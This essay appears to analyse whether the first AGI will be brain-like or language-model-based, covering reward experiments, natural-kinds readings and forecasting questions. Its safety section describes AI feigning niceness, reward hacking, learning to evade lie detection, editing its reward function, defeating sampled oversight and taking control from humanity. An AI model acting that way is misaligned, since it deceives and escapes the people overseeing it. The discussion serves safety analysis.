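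The brain's result would fall between these two. Tolman and Honzik (1930) let hungry rats wander through a maze for ten days with no food at the end. Once food appeared, the rats quickly did as well as others that had been fed there from the start, so they had evidently learned the layout without food. MuZero couldn't do this, because its training only requires its world model to predict rewards, values and policies. With no reward, it would have nothing worth learning about the maze. Byrnes thinks the cortex learns by prediction, so a brain without reward might still learn a good deal, though on his account it would have no reason to act on it.

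Nobody can set an animal's reward to zero and leave everything else alone. Removing dopamine isn't the same as removing reward, because dopamine is also necessary for normal movement. Zhou and Palmiter (1995) bred mice that couldn't make dopamine. The mice hardly moved, stopped eating and drinking, and died within about four weeks unless they received a drug that replaced it. This looks like the predicted result, but Robinson and colleagues (2005) later found that such mice could learn where food was if caffeine made them active enough.

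### Zero reward after heavy reinforcement learning

For a language model that has already had a lot of reinforcement learning, the result depends on when the reward goes to zero. If the reward goes to zero after training, very little changes. Equal rewards give GRPO no signal to update on, although the penalty for drifting from the reference copy might pull the model back towards it. A trained MuZero that kept learning would gradually lose its skill, because its value estimates would shrink towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.5, for example, its estimate for a winning position would fall from 1 to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. But a trained MuZero with fixed weights would play as well as before, so this version of the test mostly shows whether a system is still learning.

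The more informative version of the test removes reward from all of training, which leaves the base model. For a language model trained heavily with reinforcement learning, the result depends on the task. Without reward, it would have learned to write a polite email almost as well. DeepSeek-R1-Zero would have done far worse on the AIME and would almost never have completed a sufficiently long proof. Its failures would still look like a person's attempt at a proof, unlike the behavior of MuZero trained without reward.

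A higher score after reinforcement learning also doesn't prove that the reward taught the model anything. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post on Nathan Lambert's blog Interconnects, describes how University of Washington researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models with random or otherwise broken rewards. Scores on a mathematics test still rose by 15 to 20 points or more. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the models must already have had the skill. One explanation is that the limit on large changes in GRPO, the training algorithm, slightly favours answers the model already tends to give, and these models' usual approaches happened to work well. Random rewards, unlike zero rewards, still change the weights. Researchers who want to know how much a model learned from its rewards should therefore compare real rewards with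 random ones, as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo.

Developers could also build a language model that fails the zero-reward test outright. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) argues that imitating human demonstrations traps models in a "local minimum" of reasoning. It cites AlphaZero, which surpassed AlphaGo, a program first trained on human games. If developers replaced text pretraining with reward-based pretraining, the model might still be a transformer that outputs tokens, but without reward it would be as incapable as MuZero.

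### Whether human values come from culture

People's values differ widely between societies, which seems hard to explain if they all come from the same few innate circuits. One of Byrnes's readers developed this objection from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's theory of "cognitive gadgets", in which people acquire many of their mental skills from their culture. The reader suggested that infants learn that hidden objects still exist because the adults around them take it for granted, not because anyone rewards them for it. If children absorb kindness in the same way, it might not depend on innate reward, and an AI could perhaps absorb it too.

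Byrnes doubted the example. He pointed to experiments in which newly hatched chicks behaved as though hidden objects still existed, although they had never seen another animal. He also thought kindness was different from a belief about objects. There is no society in which people are honest because lying has never occurred to anyone. People choose whether to be kind each time they deal with someone, based on what they want.

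Byrnes gives culture a large role. He agrees that people pick up real new desires from those they admire, as in his skateboarding example, but he thinks they do so because of innate social drives. The reader mostly accepted this but wondered whether early imitation might shape the innate system itself.

On Byrnes's account, reward makes people care about approval, and their culture largely determines what earns it. That is a reasonable answer to the objection, although it means we could learn little about what a particular person values from a list of innate drives. The account also implies that a system trained on every book about ethics but without social drives would know what people approve of and have no reason to care. Byrnes compares such a system to a psychopath and claims that attempts to teach psychopaths empathy have only taught them to fake it better, though the research on treatment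 is more mixed.

Cannell expects data to shape an AGI's character more than reward does, but in the discussion of his 2015 post he wrote that a universal learning machine with too simple a reward function would probably turn out something like a sociopath. So he and Byrnes agree that a bad reward function can ruin an AGI, and disagree mainly about how much data can help once the reward function is adequate.

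### Whether safety results carry over

Byrnes thinks the good behaviour of current language models is almost no evidence of how a brain-like AGI would behave, because it comes from imitation. Suppose that 60 percent of a pretrained model's behaviour is sincerely nice, 1 percent is nice only as a cover for some other plan, and 39 percent is rude or incoherent. These numbers are invented, but the argument follows *Foom & Doom 2*. A brain-like AGI would never have the sincere 60 percent. In a language model, training on human preferences removes most of the 39 percent, because raters can see what is wrong with it. It can't separate sincere from feigned niceness, because they look the same to raters, so the ratio stays at 60 to 1. Training with checkable rewards then favours whatever succeeds, including cheating, so the ratio gets worse.

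The AGI's desires would also follow what the reward function's code rewards, even if the programmers meant something else. If the code penalises lies that people detect, the AGI might learn to avoid detection instead of learning to be honest. Even with a good reward function, it could learn the wrong thing. *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post in his series, distinguishes a reward function that fails to reflect the designer's intentions from a learned evaluation of plans that fails to reflect the reward function.

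A system that keeps learning would have some protection from the second failure, because the reward function would correct its estimate as soon as it carried out a bad plan. Byrnes therefore thinks this failure matters mainly when an action can't be undone, such as editing the reward function, or when the system deliberately avoids an experience that would change it, as people avoid addictive drugs. Researchers who study language models usually assume that training comes before use, so they worry about this failure in many more situations.

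He also doubts that trusted AIs could supervise brain-like ones by checking a small sample of their decisions. If an AGI has spent six months planning a company, a supervisor can't judge one of its decisions without learning most of what it has learned. Checking 0.1 percent of the decisions might then take nearly as much work as checking all of them.

Critics accept more of this argument for a system trained purely on reward than for one that starts as a language model. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggested that a language model given much more reinforcement learning could pursue results and still have humanlike goals, because it would have started from human behaviour. Another reader argued that an AGI facing an unfamiliar situation might consult its moral intuitions, as people do, and that Claude already seems to reason this way. Byrnes agreed that language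 models as used today are basically fine, but he expects the next kind of system to lack the imitation that makes them fine.

Some readers thought Byrnes was not worried enough about language models. One replied to *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that a model's goals may take far less information to specify than its knowledge of the world. The reader pointed out that a complete reinforcement-learning program fits in about 500 lines of code. If goals are similarly compact, reinforcement could replace them even if nearly all the information in the model came from pretraining. Byrnes mostly agreed but thought pretraining still mattered to goals. A base model will continue "I'm cold" with someone putting on a coat, and once a model can use tools, such expectations can become actions with a recognisably human purpose. He admitted that he couldn't calculate from first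 principles how quickly reinforcement would weaken this influence. The behaviour of today's models may therefore be an unreliable guide even to later language models.

Developers might also try to carry the good behaviour over by using a language model as the reward function of a brain-like AGI. Byrnes rejects the simple version because a powerful learner would search for answers that the language model wrongly rates highly. One reader suggested using the language model more like the brainstem's spider detector, which helps train the brain but which, the reader observed, people seldom try to trick. Nobody seems to have tested such a design at scale. If it worked, evidence about how well language models judge right and wrong would become relevant to brain-like AGI, but developers would still have to find out whether the new system had adopted those judgements or had only learned to get high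 ratings from the language model.

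## Whether "which comes first" is a well-formed question

The first AGI could be both brain-like and based on a language model, or neither, although people who ask which will come first usually assume it will be one or the other. The definitions allow this because they use different criteria. An AGI is brain-like because of how it learns and decides. It is based on a language model mostly because of its history, since its core has to be a network that developers pretrained on human-made data. An AGI that learned from scratch but took its rewards from a language model, for example, would be hard to assign to either side.

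Byrnes also uses "LLM" broadly. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the term covers systems that often involve image and sound data, post-training, tool use and surrounding software, so adding one of these doesn't by itself take a system out of the class.

### Eight systems compared

In the table, "in training" means that a system meets the criterion only while its developers are training it. The human row follows Byrnes's account of the brain, parts of which are disputed.

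| System | Learning from scratch | Lifelong learning | Model-based reinforcement learning | Built-in reward | Main source of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained language model | Yes | No | No | No | Imitation |
| Reasoning model after reinforcement learning | Yes | In training | Disputed | In training | Imitation and reinforcement, in disputed shares |
| Agent with written memory | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | In training | Same as its model |
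| Language model that updates its weights | Yes | Partly, so far | Disputed | Depends on the method | Imitation at first, then whatever selects the updates |
| AlphaZero | Yes | In training | Partly (rules supplied) | In training | Reinforcement and search |
| MuZero | Yes | In training | Yes | In training | Reinforcement and search |
| LeCun's proposal | Mostly | Intended | Planning yes, reinforcement optional | Yes | Prediction and planning |
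| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a minimal sense | Yes | Reinforcement, with much learned from others |

The lifelong-learning column is the hardest to fill in consistently. AlphaZero is one of Byrnes's examples of real continual learning, but a finished copy with fixed weights learns nothing from its next game. A reader on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, pointed out that language models also learn continually during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and stop only because developers freeze the weights before release. If a training run counts as AlphaZero's lifetime, it should count as the language model's too. Byrnes could reply that AlphaZero had to work everything out for itself, but that concerns where its capability came from. The pretrained model gets a "no" because it doesn't act during pretraining, and so isn't learning while it operates.

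AlphaZero gets "partly" for model-based reinforcement learning because programmers gave it the rules of its games, while MuZero did without them. The cells for language models depend on whether "planning" means a function or a particular mechanism. The term "world model" doesn't help much. 蒋 reports in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026), a Chinese article on the field, that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the term has become a label for everything existing AI systems lack, and that she says nobody is sure what such a model should represent.

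LeCun's row describes a planned system. His company, AMI, has raised $1.03 billion and wants to build systems that "understand the world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Persistent memory could mean lifelong learning or just a searchable archive. Transformer describes LeCun's vision as two separable bets, one on world models that learn by observation and the other on reinforcement learning. If only the bet on world models succeeds, the resulting system might plan well without having learned much from reward. His 2022 design does include a fixed cost function, which acts as a reward function with the sign reversed.

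AlphaZero and MuZero meet most of the criteria, but neither can write even simple text. The criteria identify a class of algorithm regardless of its ability. A language model modified to meet all four would be more brain-like but not necessarily an AGI.

### Three readings of the criteria

Philosophers have long disagreed about natural kinds, the categories that are supposed to reflect divisions in the world and not merely convenient ways of sorting things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains that essentialists think each kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that is necessary and sufficient for membership. On this strict reading, a system is brain-like if and only if it meets all four criteria.

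The strict reading is clear, but it excludes too much. A person with amnesia who can't form lasting memories has lost most of their lifelong learning, but nobody would say their brain had stopped being brain-like. Definitions of natural kinds that require an essential property have the same problem. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural kinds*, some philosophers argue that such definitions exclude many or even most biological species and chemical elements.

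The main alternative is to define brain-like systems by a cluster of properties. In Richard Boyd's theory of homeostatic property clusters, members of a kind share most of a set of properties, and some mechanism causes those properties to occur together. Crows resemble one another because they interbreed and have common ancestors, so a white crow is still a crow. On this reading, a brain-like system must meet most of the criteria, and some systems will be borderline cases.

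A crude score shows how much the result depends on how heavily each property counts. If a plain "yes" counts as 1, a "no" as 0 and anything in between as ½, the human gets 4, MuZero 3, a reasoning model 2½ and a pretrained language model 1. A language model that keeps updating its weights by reinforcement learning during use gets 1 each for learning from scratch and reward, and ½ each for the other two, for a total of 3. That is the same score as MuZero, which Byrnes puts in the same corner of his map as the brain. To separate the two, he would have to count some property more heavily than the others.

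It is also unclear why these four features should occur together. Evolution gave animals all four, but engineers can add or omit each one separately. The features are partly linked, though, because a system with nobody to imitate needs some other way to tell useful actions from useless ones, and reward is the obvious candidate. A system that keeps learning past the limits of human knowledge will also run out of people to imitate. So systems that don't learn by imitation might tend to have the other features too.

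This suggests that the distinction may depend mainly on where a system's capability comes from, and that the four criteria mostly follow from that. This reading explains why Byrnes groups AlphaZero with the brain and reasoning models with other language models, even though AlphaZero and reasoning models both start from random weights and receive rewards in training. It also fits his safety argument, which depends on where a system's behaviour comes from. But systems can combine imitation and reinforcement in different proportions, and there is no natural unit for measuring those proportions. LeCun's proposed system doesn't fit neatly either, because it would learn mainly by predicting what it observes, without copying anyone's behaviour. Byrnes's broader category of consequentialism would cover it, since it would choose actions by their expected results.

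The distinction can be real even if its criteria don't form a tidy cluster. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, object that Boyd's theory neglects many of the kinds that scientists use. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, argues that a property cluster is one way for a natural kind to exist and shouldn't be used to define natural kinds. Chemists, for example, can identify oxygen atoms by their number of protons, which explains the atoms' other features. If Byrnes is right, the source of capability has a similar role, although the share that comes from imitation isn't exact like a number of protons.

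Alexander's family tree in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* avoids lists of features altogether and sorts systems by descent, as biologists do when they class birds as dinosaurs. He also uses it to estimate when the next big branch will appear. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *a* years will probably last about *a* more. His figures fit the formula

P(no equally large change for another *t* years) = a / (a + t)

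Transformers are nine years old, so there is a 50 percent chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25 percent chance within about five years. These estimates depend on the choice of branches, so a question about when a new paradigm will arrive has to specify how new it must be. For example, his list also includes chain-of-thought reasoning, dated 2024, and the same formula would give a 25 percent chance of something that important within eight months.

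### Three mixed outcomes

The readings matter most if the first AGI is a mixture. The table shows which side would be right in three such cases. The outcome with a new learner has two rows because inheriting a language model's abilities is different from being taught by one.

| First AGI | All four criteria required | Cluster | Source of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with lifelong learning added | Both sides if it also plans, otherwise language models | Borderline | Language models at first, perhaps brain-like later |
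| New kind of learner that starts with a language model's abilities | Depends on when its "life" began | Probably brain-like | Depends on how much it inherited |
| New kind of learner with a language model as teacher | Brain-like | Brain-like | Brain-like |
| From-scratch learner that language-model agents discovered | Brain-like | Brain-like | Brain-like |

In a passage that a reader quotes on Astral Codex Ten, Byrnes says he happens to believe that a language model's post-training can't be modified into a "real" continual-learning algorithm. The reader didn't know why he believed this, and suspected that the obstacles were more economic than technical. Companies release new models every few months, so they have little to gain from one that learns slowly on the job. A customer whose copy had learned from its work would also have to start again with each new release.

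If it happened, both sides could claim the result. Byrnes could fairly count it as the other kind of system only if he had specified the test beforehand.

The outcome with a new learner is more likely than it might sound. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that nearly every kind of AI allows developers to mix imitation learning with reinforcement learning. They thought a brain-like program might do better if its designers altered it and added a huge amount of imitation learning, say 10²⁶ operations on the best data. Developers would have a strong incentive to try this with an early version that didn't yet work well on its own.

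Byrnes replied with another thought experiment. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she says "Huh?". Byrnes thinks a module in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would hinder her learning. He expects a mixture to be no better than a language model, and probably worse. The commenter wasn't persuaded, arguing that the question is whether developers can make some use of imitation, which they could do without making Alice simply copy Bob.

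The history of Go supports the commenter on which comes first. The original AlphaGo, a hybrid of imitation and self-play, was the first program to beat one of the world's best players, and AlphaZero surpassed it later. If AGI followed the same pattern, the hybrid would come first but the purer system would soon overtake it, so someone who asked only which came first would learn little.

A new learner that uses a language model only as a teacher is easier to classify. A child tutored by a chatbot still has a human learning algorithm. Likewise, the new learner would count as brain-like on every reading if it had to make sense of the lessons for itself. If its developers instead trained it to reproduce the tutor's sentences, it would be inheriting the language model's abilities.

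The readings also agree that a from-scratch learner wouldn't be a language model just because language-model agents discovered it. The difficulty here is deciding what counts as "AGI". Another commenter argued that language models would presumably have to surpass human researchers before they could invent a better paradigm. If they had, and could also do the rest of humanity's intellectual work, they would already have been the first AGI.

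Byrnes expects language models to help with the discovery only as useful research tools, like PyTorch and Google. He also says he isn't sure he would care if they made the discovery almost by themselves, because he worries about what happens after the new kind of system exists. This is a reasonable position about safety, but he may be asking a different question from a forecaster who wants to know what the first AGI will be. Byrnes wants to know what the first AGI that could take control from humanity will be, and it might arrive some time later.

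### Why borderline cases don't ruin the question

In 2010 it made sense to ask whether petrol or electric cars would sell better in 2030, even though anyone betting on it had to decide which side plug-in hybrids belonged to. Similarly, "which comes first" has a clear answer in some cases. On every reading, it would be a win for language models if one with fixed weights and a good set of notes could do all human intellectual work, and a win for Byrnes if a program began with random weights, learned in a virtual world without copying any human text and reached human level on ten chips.

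The classes also lead people to expect different things. Byrnes guesses that training human-level AGI would take a thousandth as many operations as training GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² instead of 2 × 10²⁵. In *Foom & Doom 1* he infers that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence. He therefore thinks it would help governments only slightly to know where all the giant data centres are and what they are running. If AGI needs those data centres, that information would be a large part of what a regulator needs.

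However, the commenter who expected developers to mix methods also thought that an early brain-like algorithm would be inefficient. In their view, somebody would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. In that case, the first brain-like AGI would also come from a giant data centre, and its electricity use wouldn't show which type of AGI it was.

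To judge whether a system is safe, engineers need to know more than whether it is classed as brain-like or based on language models. An engineer who wants to rely on tests of current models needs to know whether the new system inherited their behaviour and whether it has kept learning since, and both could be true of the same system.

### Versions a forecaster could resolve

In 2025, one commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65 percent chance that language models "basically scaled to AGI" and were the key paradigm. The commenter counted reinforcement learning on agentic tasks as part of that paradigm if it started from a language model. They called the view not very well considered, but found it hard to imagine going above 90 percent or below 30.

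Assuming that AGI arrives before 2035 can greatly change the odds of which kind comes first. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance to AGI from language models before 2035, 10 percent to brain-like AGI before 2035, 60 percent to brain-like AGI after that, and 10 percent to no AGI at all. The chance that language models come first is 67 percent (20/30) if AGI arrives before 2035, but 22 percent (20/90) if it arrives at any time. This forecaster would agree with the commenter's figure and still think Byrnes was probably right.

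Any version of the question needs a test for AGI that doesn't depend on which class a system belongs to. An independent panel could draw 200 tasks from at least 50 desk jobs, with each task taking a skilled person about a month, and require a system to complete 90 percent of them to a professional standard without human help. The test should include some jobs that the panel has invented, so that a system has to learn them. It should also limit how much instruction the system gets. A reader on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that an agent that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that an employee picks up in 5 to 10. The panel might allow ten times as many demonstrations as an employee gets.

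With that test in place, a forecaster could ask any of these questions about the first system to pass:

1. **Inheritance.** Had developers trained its network, or any network whose weights or outputs it copied, to produce the next token on more than 10 billion tokens of text? A "yes" means it had more text to imitate than anyone could read in a lifetime.
2. **Source of capability.** Take 100 checkable tasks that the system completes at the first attempt. Give 1,000 attempts at each to its last version that had neither received rewards nor copied a model that had. Does that earlier version complete fewer than 10 of them? If so, the system owes its reliability on those tasks mainly to reinforcement.
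3. **Computing.** Did its training take fewer than 10²⁴ operations, including the training of any network it copied? That is 50 times Byrnes's guess and a twentieth of what GPT-4 took.

The inheritance question is the easiest to settle, because anyone with the company's training records could answer it. Under that question, both the language model with lifelong learning and the learner that inherited a language model's abilities count as AGI based on language models. The question about the source of capability is closer to what Byrnes means, but answering it would require the company's cooperation and 100,000 attempts at long tasks, which would be expensive. The computing question is directly about the consequence that matters to governments, whatever the algorithm. One commenter estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations, perhaps roughly what a brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in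 2025. At that price, 10²⁴ operations would cost under $700,000, which a small group could afford.

A forecaster should expect the answers to differ. A language model after years of reinforcement could get a "yes" on inheritance and reinforcement but a "no" on training with little computing power. The commenter who gave language models 65 percent gave only about 3 percent to a much more extreme version of the computing question. In that scenario, a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. The estimate assumes that the other groups aren't deliberately holding back. Byrnes thinks something close to this is quite plausible, so the two disagree sharply about an event that both could describe without the word "brain-like".
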